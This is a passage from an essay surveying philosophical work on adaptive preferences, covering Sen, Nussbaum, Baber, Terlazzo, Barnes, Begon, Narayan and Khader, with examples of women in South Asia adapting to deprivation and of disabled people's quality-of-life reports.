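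Agarwal also doubts that women are as selfless as they seem. Mothers in northern South Asia often favour their sons over their daughters, and she asks whether altruism would be "so obviously sex-selective". A mother there will probably depend on a son when she is old or widowed, so feeding him well is also a way of looking after herself. Women who gave up their claims to family land in favour of their brothers may have done so to secure support they expected to need. Agarwal says a growing number of Bangladeshi village women now claim their land, as that support becomes less reliable.

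The disagreement affects what would help a wife get more. If Sen is right, she may need to see that she deserves more. Agarwal thinks she usually knows this already and needs property, income and the support of other women, so that she can expect to get more when she asks for it.

Agarwal's cases refute the idea that women in these societies generally accept their position, but like Scott's examples, they don't show how many do. She allows that women may believe in some arrangements that benefit men, such as leaving child care to mothers, and that women in richer peasant families are more likely to insist on having sons. Some of her own evidence also supports Sen, because it shows that some women needed information as well as power. Women who had joined groups run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, said, "Before our minds were rusty, now they shine," and explained that they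 had not previously known their rights to rations and medical services.

Agarwal's objection is strong against Sen's account of bargaining, but it hardly affects what he says about health. A woman can know exactly how much less rice she gets than her husband without knowing that her constant tiredness is a treatable disease.

### Sick people in healthy states

Sen returned to the subject of health in a short editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, *Health* (2002). He accepts that people are the best judges of their own pain, since someone who feels pain is in pain, but they may be poor judges of whether they have a disease. A person who grows up where many people are ill and there are few doctors may think that symptoms of a preventable disease are normal.

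Sen compares reported illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States. Kerala has India's highest literacy and longest life expectancy, about 74 years at the time, but by far the country's highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has poor schools and medical care, and its people die younger, yet its rate of reported illness is among the lowest. Reported rates of the same diseases are even higher in the United States than in Kerala. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three.

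Sen argues that people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar because education and medical care help them notice it. The gap also appears among people of the same age, so Kerala's older population can't fully explain it. But people in Kerala may also have more illness, because good medical care keeps people with heart disease or diabetes alive for many years, and more of them would have died in Bihar.

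Studies of individuals at first seem to contradict Sen. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study by Subramanian and others (2009) of Indian surveys, in which people with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting an illness as more educated people. If a lack of schooling stopped people from noticing illness, we would expect the less educated to report less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern for social and economic status in a 2014 national survey. The evidence on wealth is mixed, since *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer people die younger.

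These findings are compatible with Sen's comparison of states. For example, 8% of poor people and 5% of rich people might report an illness in Bihar, compared with 25% and 18% in Kerala. The poor would then report more illness than the rich in each state, while people in Kerala would still report far more than people in Bihar. What people regard as normal may depend more on where they live than on their schooling. Chen and Mahal (2010) found some support for this in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*. They compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and disease, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health.

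The most direct test of self-reported health is to examine the people who report it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their own health with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. This confirms that self-reports can be badly wrong, but it does not show that people had adapted. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a rich man whose blood pressure has never been measured may not know he has it either.

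Self-reports can still be informative. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* (2021) cites a 1997 review, which found that in most studies people's ratings of their own health helped predict who would die, even after researchers accounted for other information. A person who feels worse than her neighbours is probably less healthy than they are. But the ratings are unreliable for comparing groups with different ideas of normal health, and Singur's widows and widowers may have been two such groups.

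Fewer studies have tested directly whether poor people become satisfied with being poor. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi used German surveys that questioned the same people year after year. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor.

Sen can accept this result, because satisfaction is an unreliable measure even if only some deprived people adapt. But if most do not adapt, many poor people will say they are dissatisfied, and a government that listens to them will make fewer mistakes than he suggests. The German study also leaves out the people who worried him most. It followed people who became poor and could remember a better life, whereas many of the women Sen wrote about had been deprived since childhood.

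## Nussbaum on Jayamma and Vasanti

Martha Nussbaum, who had worked with Sen on capabilities, went to India in the late 1990s and talked to women who had put up with poverty or violence for years. She tells their stories in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), an article drawn from the book, she argues that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are bad bases for social policy. This argument requires her to explain which preferences she means and how she can identify them.

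### What the women put up with

Vasanti lived in Gujarat, in western India. Her husband drank and gambled away the household money. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy for the cash the local government offered, so she had no children who might have helped her. He also abused her, and she stayed with him for years. Nussbaum thinks Vasanti never liked the abuse but took it to be part of a woman's lot, and did not yet think of it as violating her rights.

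Vasanti also had little reason to think she could leave. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her book, Nussbaum explains that an abused wife's own family will probably refuse to take her back, that she probably lacks the skills to earn a living, and that the law does little to help her. Vasanti was lucky. According to Nussbaum's *What Makes Life Good?* in The Nation, her brothers let her live in their shop, where she earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, and lent her money for a second sewing machine. She disliked depending on them, and then discovered the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation that works with poor women. Later she and a friend spent much of their time helping other battered women report their husbands to the police.

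Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her family also divided its income in her husband's favour. She never protested about either. Nussbaum writes that she "didn't waste time yearning for another way" and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her.

The other women lived in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in south-east India. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until the government ran a consciousness-raising programme there. They then protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

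These women were missing different things.

| | A sense of entitlement | Information | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasanti | Lacked it, on Nussbaum's reading | Knew the beatings were bad, but not that her family would take her in | Had one, by luck |
| Jayamma | Lacked it, on Nussbaum's reading | Knew that men earned more | Had none |
| The village women | Apparently lacked it | Did not know how bad their water and diet were | Had to get it from the government |

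Nussbaum describes Vasanti as acquiescing without being content. A refuge would have helped her even if nobody had ever mentioned rights to her. The village women needed somebody to tell them about clean water and then to pipe it. Jayamma already knew that the kiln underpaid women. Persuading her that this was unjust would not have given her a better job, but she might have needed that sense of injustice before she would join other women in asking for more.

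We know what the village women used to feel only from what they said after the programme had taught them to be angry. People who change their minds do not always remember their old opinions accurately, so these women may have complained about the water more than they recalled.

### Between two extremes

Nussbaum looks for a position between two extremes. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for policy. It respects people by not telling them what to want. But it gives a government no reason to change Jayamma's wages, and it counts the programme in Andhra Pradesh as a harm until the pipes arrived, because the programme made people discontented before it brought them any benefit.

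At the other extreme, which she calls Platonism, a government works out by argument what is good for people and pays no attention to what they want. This would have got the village its water. But it discards what people learn from living their own lives and shows no respect for their wishes. Nussbaum thinks desire is more intelligent than this view implies. Custom can blunt people's desires for food, health, safety and the use of their minds, but in her view it cannot remove them.

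One compromise is to count only well-informed desires, though Enoch doubted this. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that it doesn't exclude what she calls slavish desires. The usual tests require full information and no psychosis, and a woman can meet both requirements and still want to serve.

Suppose Meena wants her daughter to leave school at ten. She knows what schooling costs, what educated women earn, and that girls elsewhere stay until eighteen. She wants this because she believes girls matter less than boys, so money spent on them is wasted. Information about schools won't change her mind, because she isn't wrong about any of these facts.

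Superson adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that the person must appreciate her own equal worth. She argues that anyone who does would find it irrational to adopt such desires. This condition handles Meena's case if Meena applies it to her daughter as well as herself. But the condition is itself a moral claim that Meena rejects, so the test no longer relies only on giving people information and letting them make up their own minds.

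Nussbaum accepts that conclusion and goes further. Her example is a set of videos that SEWA made to show women what they could do. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, or that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call the result progress. She concludes that we approve of the real videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

A defender of informed desire could answer that the second set of videos would have misinformed the women. This answer works against a video that lies about the law or wages, but less clearly against the claim that "women were made for physical abuse", which no survey could refute. We can call that claim misinformation only if we know it is false, and we know this only because we have some view of what women are worth. Nussbaum's argument therefore succeeds where the dispute is about values, though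 many of the women SEWA taught may only have needed facts.

Nussbaum makes a similar complaint about Elster, who located the fault in how a preference forms. Adults stop expecting to be the best opera singer in the world, often without noticing, and nobody objects. Nussbaum says Elster needs "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to distinguish this case from Jayamma's.

### The list as a standard

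Nussbaum's own theory lists ten central capabilities: life of a normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses, imagination and thought, emotional attachment, practical reason, relations with other people on terms of dignity, concern for other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each.

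The list determines which preferences count when people set those guarantees. If someone doesn't want literacy or equal rights out of habit, that preference "will not count in the social choice function", while an equally habitual preference *for* them will. So even if a thousand women like Jayamma accepted unequal pay, that would not be a reason against an equal pay law. This doesn't mean that an official may overrule any of them about her own life.

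Nussbaum still gives desire a secondary role in justifying her list of capabilities. She thinks people's judgments are more reliable when they have respect, knowledge and enough to live on, and are free from intimidation, so what they want in those conditions helps to confirm the list. She also argues that no political arrangement lasts unless people come to want it, and that people who have had these capabilities seldom want to give them up. Their reluctance is better evidence than the contentment of people who never had the capabilities, although schools and campaigns teach people to want things too.

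If women are left free to choose, much of the worry about paternalism is answered, but Nussbaum admits that this approach brings in a value of its own. She means choice that involves critical reflection, and many people don't live that way. If a woman thinks a good wife should not weigh up alternatives, the state will still have arranged for her to do so.

The list also leaves much undecided. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, points out that a life of eighty-five years is normal in a rich country but abnormally long by historical standards, and asks whether governments should spend money on the very old or on people in poor countries who die young. A farmer who is losing livestock to an endangered predator may have trouble living "with concern for" nature. Nussbaum can reply that she only meant to set a minimum, which is enough to settle the case of clean water in Andhra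 Pradesh.

### Baber's objection that the women wanted better all along

Baber, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed the women. Baber takes Nussbaum to use "desire" to mean a felt yearning that brings frustration if it goes unsatisfied. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. People can prefer things they don't yearn for, and even things they have never heard of. A student who signs up for Spanish may prefer Sanskrit, in this sense, if she would have chosen it had she known it existed.

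Baber ranks Jayamma's options like this:

1. A better job, and no frustration
2. The job she has, and no frustration
3. The job she has, and frustration

Nobody was offering Jayamma the first, so the second was the best she could get, and staying calm about the kiln was good sense. Vasanti would have preferred a home without beatings, but she put up with occasional beatings because she thought the only alternative was the street. Baber says she would make the same choice, and suspects that many privileged observers would too if they were honest. She also doubts that the village women, if asked before the programme, would have said they disliked clean water and enjoyed being malnourished.

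If she is right, utilitarians can answer Sen and Nussbaum by measuring how high a person's situation falls in her own ranking of options, including those she can't have, rather than how satisfied she feels. Jayamma is badly off by that measure however calm she is, and a better job would make her better off.

For contrast, Baber describes the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery. Several employees held hostage became attached to the robbers, and one, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with them. Ehnmark later said that in such a situation all your values change in some way. Baber thinks the hostages' preferences really had changed, because they did not escape when they had the chance. But Vasanti left once her family would have her, and the village women demanded better conditions once they thought they could get them.

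The objection is very strong for Vasanti. Baber says she believed "falsely, but with justification" that leaving meant destitution, and Nussbaum's own account of what usually happens to such wives supports the justification. The objection is plausible for the village women too, and is consistent with Nussbaum's view that custom never entirely removes the desire for health. Baber and Nussbaum's disagreement here is partly about a word, since both think the women did not complain and would take clean water if someone supplied it.

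Jayamma's case is different because the ranking Baber attributes to her covers only her own jobs. A woman might gladly accept better pay and still think that men ought to earn more than women. Nussbaum's claim was about whether Jayamma thought the wages were *wrong*. Baber calls that claim highly speculative, because Nussbaum reports no discussion with Jayamma about rights or about what it is to be a person. The objection is fair, and Narayan and Khader make similar ones about how Western feminists read women in other cultures. But Baber is also guessing, since she mentions no occasion when anyone offered Jayamma a better job.

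Surveys seem to show that many women accept rules that harm them. Baber cites a report that in nineteen countries a third or more of women, and 96% in Rwanda, said a husband could be justified in beating his wife. She suggests that many of them took the question to be about the local rules, as someone might say that a driver may park here on Sundays without having any opinion about parking. The share of women who said beating could be justified fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39% to 10% over a similar period in Benin. Secondary schooling and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. Baber infers that as women learned how people live elsewhere, they began to distinguish what the local code allows from what is right.

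The figures fit this explanation, but they would look the same if many women had sincerely believed that husbands were entitled to hit them and had then stopped believing it, perhaps because schools teach values as well as facts. Researchers could find out more by asking women both what people around them accept and what they themselves think right, and comparing the answers.

Baber allows that some women who know all the facts and alternatives may still prefer a code that subordinates them. Her theory gives no grounds for objecting to their situation. She thinks such women are rare, and she may be right, but Meena is one of them. Superson's objection to informed desires also applies to Baber's informed preferences.

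### Terlazzo on respect

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), Rosa Terlazzo objects to what a government would be saying about people who disagree with Nussbaum's list, not to guaranteeing women schools and clean water. She separates two forms of respect that a state owes its citizens. It shows *primary recognition respect* by letting them live according to their own convictions, and *secondary recognition respect* by treating them as authorities on their own good, so that they can believe their way of life is worth pursuing.

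Nussbaum's view gives people the first of these, because it guarantees them opportunities without forcing them to use any, but Terlazzo thinks it denies them the second. Citizens can live by the US Constitution's rule that each state has two senators without thinking the rule true. The Declaration of Independence, however, calls it self-evident that all men are created equal, which implies that those who deny it are mistaken about value. In her view, a state that adopted Nussbaum's list as an account of what makes a life fully human would be making a statement like the Declaration's. Terlazzo's example is a woman who, after careful thought, finds uncut female genitals ugly. Even if the law let her have the surgery, her government would be telling her that her conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

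By the late 1990s Nussbaum was trying to avoid this by presenting the list, following the political philosopher John Rawls, as a political agreement that people with very different religions and philosophies could all endorse. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences never changed to fit this approach. Nussbaum holds that a capability has an internal part as well as an external one. A woman with a shelf of books can't read unless someone has taught her. Terlazzo extends this to caring for other people. A man raised to think only of himself is surrounded by people he could care for, but if he sees no value in doing so, she says, he is in a meaningful sense unable to. If that is right, someone who sees no value in an item on the list lacks the capability for it, so nobody can have the capability and knowingly reject the item.

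This last step is too quick. A person can see the point of something without agreeing that it is worth having. A former nun may understand why people value chastity and have decided that they are wrong. Nussbaum could say that the capability requires only understanding, in which case a woman who understands what school offers can reject it without lacking anything.

Terlazzo has a better argument about two women who both think it wrong for girls to go to school. One went to school herself and the other had no chance to. If Nussbaum calls both preferences adaptive because of their content, she gives up her claim to be neutral between ways of life. If she calls only the second woman's preference adaptive, that woman can lose the label only by changing her mind, even if she later goes to school and thinks it over for years. The only woman whose opinion the state never took seriously would then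 be the one who had already been deprived of schooling.

Terlazzo would instead count a preference as adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could still help officials notice what stops people from reflecting, but it would not settle which preferences are adaptive. This test treats the two women alike once both have had the chance to reflect in better circumstances. Its drawback is that it is another informed-desire test, and someone with Meena's opinions might pass it. Terlazzo accepts this because she thinks a conviction that survives good conditions deserves respect whatever it is. Applying the test also requires predicting what a person would think in a life she hasn't had, and in Jayamma's case the prediction would be nearly as speculative as anything in Nussbaum.

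### Disabled people who say their lives are good

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Both those who rated their lives highly and those who rated them poorly said quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships. Such interviews are better for learning how people explain their lives than for estimating how many are happy. Still, nearly half gave a lower rating, so the respondents were not simply calling any life good.

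The Independent Living Institute, a disability organisation, lists studies with similar results. In one, three quarters of people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In another, patients in rehabilitation after such injuries reported about as much depression as the general population, while hospital staff consistently thought the patients were more depressed than they reported.

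If we discount Jayamma's calm, it seems we should discount these answers too. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes says she thinks Nussbaum's theory has this result and that it is a reason to reject the theory. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) sets out Barnes's argument. A disabled person lacks one or more goods on Nussbaum's list, such as physical health or the full use of the senses, so by that list a disabled life is worse than a similar life without the disability. Someone who prefers the worse life after losing the better one has an adaptive preference, so Nussbaum has to disregard it.

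Nussbaum's argument is also circular. She says that agreement across cultures supports her list, but she counts only people with reliable preferences, and she treats habitual preferences against the list as unreliable. Anyone who says that a life can go well without some item on the list therefore gives her a reason to discount their view.

Barnes would separate preferences that come from who a person is from those that come from what others have done to her. Sexuality belongs in the first group, where she also puts disability, and an abused wife's loyalty belongs in the second. Her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* defends the related *mere-difference view*, on which being disabled makes someone different without in itself making her worse off. Kahane and Savulescu object that this view cannot explain why it would be wrong to cause a disability.

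The two sorts of preference are hard to tell apart when people disagree about what belongs to a person's nature. Defenders of men's rule over their wives said that women are submissive by nature. Barnes would reject this claim, but as Mill saw, nobody can test it by observing women who grew up under that rule.

Jessica Begon keeps Nussbaum's approach but changes its test for unreliable preferences. Her test applies when we use preferences as evidence about justice rather than well-being, a distinction that *Disability, rationality, and justice* also draws. She proposes that we disregard a person's rejection of a central capability only if that person has never had it. For the rejection to count, the person must have had the capability but needn't value it. This avoids the circularity, and it also helps with Terlazzo's two women, because the preference of the one who missed school counts once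 she has been able to go. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be doing what is best by her own standards, and Begon doesn't call her irrational. Begon says only that the mother's choice isn't evidence of how much food other women are entitled to.

Begon argues that most disabled people's satisfaction then counts, because most disabilities need not take away any capability on the list. Using the senses doesn't require all five, and she quotes a deafblind writer whose world "breathes and throbs with life" through touch. Deaf people often miss out on education or work because other people have organised schools and jobs for the hearing. A few conditions, such as chronic pain or severe paralysis, remove a central capability whatever society does. Someone with one of these conditions may be right that her own life is good, but her contentment would not be a reason to stop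 funding pain relief for others.

She accepts the awkward consequence that if a society removed all the disadvantages it had attached to deafness, nobody would be entitled to a cure, because hearing isn't on the list. That will satisfy many people who have been deaf from birth, but it's harder on a musician who goes deaf at fifty and wants her hearing back, a preference nobody has any reason to call adaptive.

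Begon's test still gives different results for Jayamma and a contented deaf person, and even someone who doubts the list has good reason to treat them differently. Sen's widows may have been wrong about their own health, and Vasanti was wrong about whether her family would take her in. A woman who has been deaf for thirty years knows more about being deaf than her doctor does, though she may know less about what it would be like to hear. In the study of spinal injuries, the hospital staff misjudged the patients' feelings. Also, nobody has power over the deaf woman just because she is deaf, so accepting her word that life is good does not excuse anyone the way accepting Jayamma's would excuse the kiln owner.

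## Khader and Narayan on women who bargain with unjust rules

Rekha, a hypothetical woman in a village in northern India, cooks for six people. She serves her husband and sons first, then her mother-in-law and daughter, and eats what is left. It is usually too little, and she has been anaemic for years. When a health worker asks whether she minds, she says that this is how a good wife eats.

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes the Pirzada women of Old Delhi. They belong to a Sufi Muslim community that practises *purdah*, the seclusion of women, and they wear a burqa when they go out. They say the burqa makes them giddy in hot weather, and that they can't see properly in it and trip into drains. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that purdah has limited their schooling and their visits to shops and relatives, and they call themselves "frogs in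 a well" because they know so little of what goes on around them.

The women also have reasons for wearing the burqa. Many regard it as part of who they are, and would find going out without it more uncomfortable than wearing it in the heat. It has practical uses too. A woman in a hurry can put it on over her old housework clothes and go out. She can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend instead, and pass him in the street without being recognized.

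### Prisoners and dupes

Narayan, an Indian philosopher working in the United States, thinks that Western feminists tend to imagine such women in one of two ways. A *prisoner of patriarchy* shares the Western observer's opinions and veils only because others force her to. A *dupe of patriarchy* veils because she believes everything her culture teaches about women. The Pirzada women fit neither description. They joke about water buffaloes, which suggests they don't accept everything they were taught, and they would miss the burqa, which suggests they don't veil only because they are forced to.

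On Narayan's account, women who accept veiling and seclusion are choosing a bundle. It includes the approval of family elders and a good reputation, which they want, and the heat of the veil and a lack of schooling, which they don't. They have no power to separate the parts. A woman's choice of the bundle shows that she prefers it to the alternatives open to her, but not that she likes every part or thinks anyone had the right to tie the parts together.

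Narayan calls this "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. In a 1988 article, Kandiyoti argued that each system of male dominance has rules under which women give something up and get something back, and that women develop strategies within those rules. In what she called classic patriarchy, which she found from North Africa to East Asia, a bride joins her husband's family with less power than almost anyone else in it. She gains security by having sons, and when they marry she has authority over their wives.

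In such a family, a woman is rewarded for her obedience only late in life. This helps to explain why older women often enforce the rules, and why some women resist changes that would seem to free them. If her sons move to the city and set up their own homes, a woman of fifty loses the reward for thirty years of obedience. A reformer who offers her independence at that age offers her very little. So she may sincerely defend the system, but that doesn't show she would have chosen it at fifteen.

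"Bargain" is a misleading word in one respect, because nobody negotiated these terms with her. Like Mill's bride, she has not consented to them.

Narayan suspects that people see the terms of a bargain more clearly when the pressure to accept it is obvious. Many women she knew in India were under strong pressure to accept arranged marriages, and she thinks some who yielded knew very well what they were getting into. Subtle pressure, such as the pressure on Western women to wear makeup, may not feel like pressure. *Erreur de diagnostic* (Lemay 2020) quotes her complaint that Western feminists "overemphasize constraints and underemphasize choice in Other cultural contexts" and make the opposite mistake at home. Her judgement of the women she knew is plausible, but a woman can be realistic about one part of her life and not another. Rekha may know exactly what she lost by marrying and still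 mistake her anaemia for ordinary tiredness.

Narayan's case is more persuasive than many others because readers can see what the women complained about. Di Tullio reports that the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised Nussbaum on this point, finding it strange that Nussbaum's three-hundred-page book quotes Vasanti and Jayamma directly only once each.

Narayan opposes banning the burqa in response to these complaints, because forced unveiling exposes women to the police just as forced veiling does. She asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. She supports schooling, jobs and laws that protect women from relatives who force them to veil. Her thin test of autonomy limits what the state may forbid. It requires only that the person choosing be a normal adult whom nobody is literally coercing, so a choice can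 pass even if it was the only morally acceptable option the woman had.

The test is suitable for that purpose but too weak for others. Mill's bride would pass it, so passing can't show that a choice justifies anyone's authority. The test is also hard for the state to apply, because officials can't easily tell which women have relatives who threaten them. If ten women in a hundred veil under threat, a ban on veiling takes a choice away from the other ninety, and the relatives of the ten may stop letting them out at all.

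### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher at the City University of New York, agrees with much of this criticism, but she keeps the term "adaptive preference". She thinks that some preferences formed in bad conditions do harm the people who have them, and that public institutions should respond. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) gives a three-part definition, which the philosopher Ann Cudd quotes in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In paraphrase, a preference is adaptive if:

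1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. she formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing;
3. we believe she might change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

Rekha's preference conflicts with her basic flourishing because she is undernourished. The custom of eating last does not by itself conflict with basic flourishing, so if there were enough food for everyone, Khader would have no reason to object to the order of serving.

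She formed the preference in poverty, in a household where others decided what a wife deserved. Khader avoids saying that such circumstances cause the preference, because she does not want to present women as mere victims of them. The first two conditions of her definition would therefore also cover a poor woman who starves herself because of an illness that rich women also get, even though poverty had nothing to do with her preference. The third condition would exclude this woman, because better circumstances would probably not change her mind. So Khader's definition does depend on causes, at least indirectly.

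The health worker can only guess whether Rekha might change her mind, but she would have good grounds for thinking so if she learned that other women in the village began to eat properly once there was more food and they had talked it over. The definition's reference to what "we believe" creates a difficulty, however. Two health workers who agree on every fact about Rekha today could disagree about whether she has an adaptive preference, because one expects her to change and the other doesn't. The definition also implies that if nothing would ever change her mind, she has no adaptive preference, even if she eats very little.

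Khader's definition covers different people from Elster's. Lemay gives the example of a traveller who just misses a connection and persuades himself that four more hours at the station will be restful. He resembles Elster's fox, but he falls outside Khader's definition because the wait does him no serious harm. Rekha falls within it but need not resemble the fox, since she may be quite aware of what she is doing and still think a full meal is a fine thing.

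### Three ways to misread a choice

Most of Khader's advice to aid workers concerns preferences that seem harmful and are not what they seem. She names three characteristic mistakes.

*Psychologizing the structural* means blaming a person's attitudes for a choice that her options explain. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, an essay for the magazine The Philosopher, Khader discusses girls who leave school early to marry. A girl may leave because the school is violent, or because she would find no decent job after finishing and marriage offers some security. Some writers on development say instead that such girls lack the ability to make decisions about their lives, which implies that the remedy is to raise their aspirations. Projects that ignore the girls' circumstances can do harm, and Khader mentions girls who lose access to microcredit and other programmes because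 they have left school.

Cudd calls the underlying point familiar, and Baber made much the same argument about Jayamma.

*Misidentifying trade-offs* means treating flourishing as one quantity, when it consists of separate goods that can conflict. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. She has weighed the risk against the income and physical safety she would lose if she angered him, and decided to accept it. An official who looks only at her health may wrongly conclude that she does not care about herself or can't stand up to him.

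Cudd finds the example odd, because physical security could simply be the most important good here. The woman would then be choosing to die later of HIV rather than sooner from starvation or assault. This seems right, but it hardly weakens Khader's warning. The official is still wrong to measure only one good, even if it is the most important one. The woman's choice is the best available, but it still exposes her to a deadly disease, so her having chosen sensibly is no reason to leave her situation as it is.

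*Confusing difference with deprivation* means mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, explains that this happens when people treat a local detail as part of the ideal. For example, someone from a place where most people eat rice may demand that everyone have rice, when she only has reason to demand that everyone have enough to eat.

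Khader thinks French critics of the hijab made the same mistake. Drawing on the historian Joan Scott, she describes their distress that young women were covering their beautiful faces. On Scott's account, the critics assumed that sexual equality requires women to be on view to men in public, because French women were. Scott thought both the French customs and the Muslim customs requiring the hijab were patriarchal, but the critics could see this only in the Muslim ones. Khader doesn't claim that the hijab empowers women in France.

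The Pirzada women show that one custom can involve both a difference, in their sense of who they are in a burqa, and a deprivation, in their lack of schooling. They complain of the lack of schooling themselves, so an outsider can call it a deprivation without imposing a foreign standard.

Okin worried that criticism of this kind makes it impossible to object to women's oppression anywhere. Khader replies that the mistake is to ask how bad a culture is, not to make moral judgements. When the anthropologist Sondra Hale gave a paper on Sudanese women, she pointed out their higher rates of employment and political representation in the 1960s. Her American audience was judging how bad Sudanese culture was, and could not get past infibulation, a severe form of genital cutting, to consider the rest of her evidence. Khader would rather ask which particular changes would reduce the oppression of particular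 women. Someone who asks this can condemn infibulation and also learn from the employment figures.

In 2013 Khader applied these warnings to identifying adaptive preferences in practice. She distinguished paradigmatic cases from look-alikes, in which a woman seems to perpetuate her own deprivation but the explanation is different. Rekha's health worker might find any of the following.

| What the health worker learns | Kind of case | What might help |
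|---|---|---|
| Rekha's husband hits her if she takes more | Lack of options | Protection and an income |
| Her sons need strength to earn, and she will depend on them in old age | Trade-off | More food, or a pension |
| She eats last by custom, but gets enough, and her anaemia has another cause | Difference | Treatment for the anaemia |
| She thinks everyone her age is this tired | Missing information | A blood test |
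| She thinks women deserve less food than men | Paradigmatic adaptive preference | More food, and a chance to reconsider |

Rekha's remark about good wives is compatible with every row of the table. The women Bina Agarwal studied, who hid savings from their husbands, might have said the same thing to a stranger.

Later writers disagree about how broadly to apply the term "adaptive preference". *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with money. Following Khader, people usually classify this as an adaptive preference, since the mother's choice seems to perpetuate the oppression. The paper argues that such cases are not adaptive preferences at all, and reserves the term for psychological traits. Cudd similarly asks why, if nothing is wrong with the preference, we should not say that the person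 made a choice under bad conditions. The narrower usage is clearer, and it makes an official who reads a report less likely to send a counsellor to a mother who needs food.

### Why Khader rejects autonomy as the test

Many philosophers would say that the preference of the woman in the table's last row is not autonomous. Khader rejects both main ways of making this claim precise.

*Procedural* theories of autonomy judge a preference by how a person came to have it or how she regards it, for example whether she endorses it on reflection. They do not restrict what the preference is for. *Substantive* theories also restrict what an autonomous person can want or believe, or require her to have attitudes such as self-respect. Natalie Stoljar argues that a woman does not act autonomously if she has internalised an oppressive norm, such as the idea that her worth lies in her beauty. The political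 theorist Monique Deveaux notes that both sides of the debate over banning headscarves and face veils appeal to autonomy. Supporters of bans rely on a substantive ideal, which requires the content of a woman's choices to be compatible with the liberal value of personal autonomy.

A procedural test is attractive because it respects different ideas of a good life. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that it picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. Suppose Rekha has thought hard about her duties as a wife and wholeheartedly endorses eating less. Her neighbour eats a good dinner every evening because her mother did, without ever thinking about it. On many procedural tests, Rekha's preference is the autonomous one, so a health worker using such a test would visit the neighbour instead of Rekha. Khader concludes that we need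 some theory of what is good for people.

Her argument appeals to intuitions about which preferences are autonomous, and there is some evidence on what ordinary people think. *Adaptive Preferences*, published in 2023, surveyed members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, and tended to see these attitudes as rational, free and expressive of who she is. This counts against theories that say adaptation must involve irrationality or a lack of autonomy, at least if those theories are meant to capture ordinary usage. The survey records what respondents thought of the woman described, so it can't show how women in that position think.

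Two other results bear on Narayan and Khader. Changing the cultural setting of the story made no difference. One would expect a difference if people generally took foreign women for dupes, but Narayan was criticising feminist writers, and a short story about one woman may not bring out a stereotype. The survey also found some tendency to blame the victim, and answers varied by gender and political orientation. So people may respect a woman's choices as free and still not sympathise with her.

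Substantive theories would give the answer the health worker wants, because Rekha has accepted a norm that values her less. Khader mainly objects that such theories weaken the protection against paternalism for oppressed people, who are the most likely to absorb norms of this kind.

She also compares a girl who learns that it is wrong for women to earn money with a boy who learns that he should earn because he is a boy. Both took their beliefs from the people around them. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but it is hard to see why she would be less autonomous than the boy. A substantive theorist could consistently answer that the boy isn't autonomous either, but if ordinary upbringing destroys autonomy, hardly anyone has it.

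Khader mentions Patricia Hill Collins, María Lugones and Narayan, who argue that oppression makes people especially perceptive about how society works and how to assert themselves in it. Frederick Douglass and his friends showed this perceptiveness when they hid an escape plan from everyone around them. But slaves also stayed "thoughtless", as Douglass put it, when masters gave them no time to think, so oppression doesn't reliably sharpen people's judgement.

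### Cudd's objection

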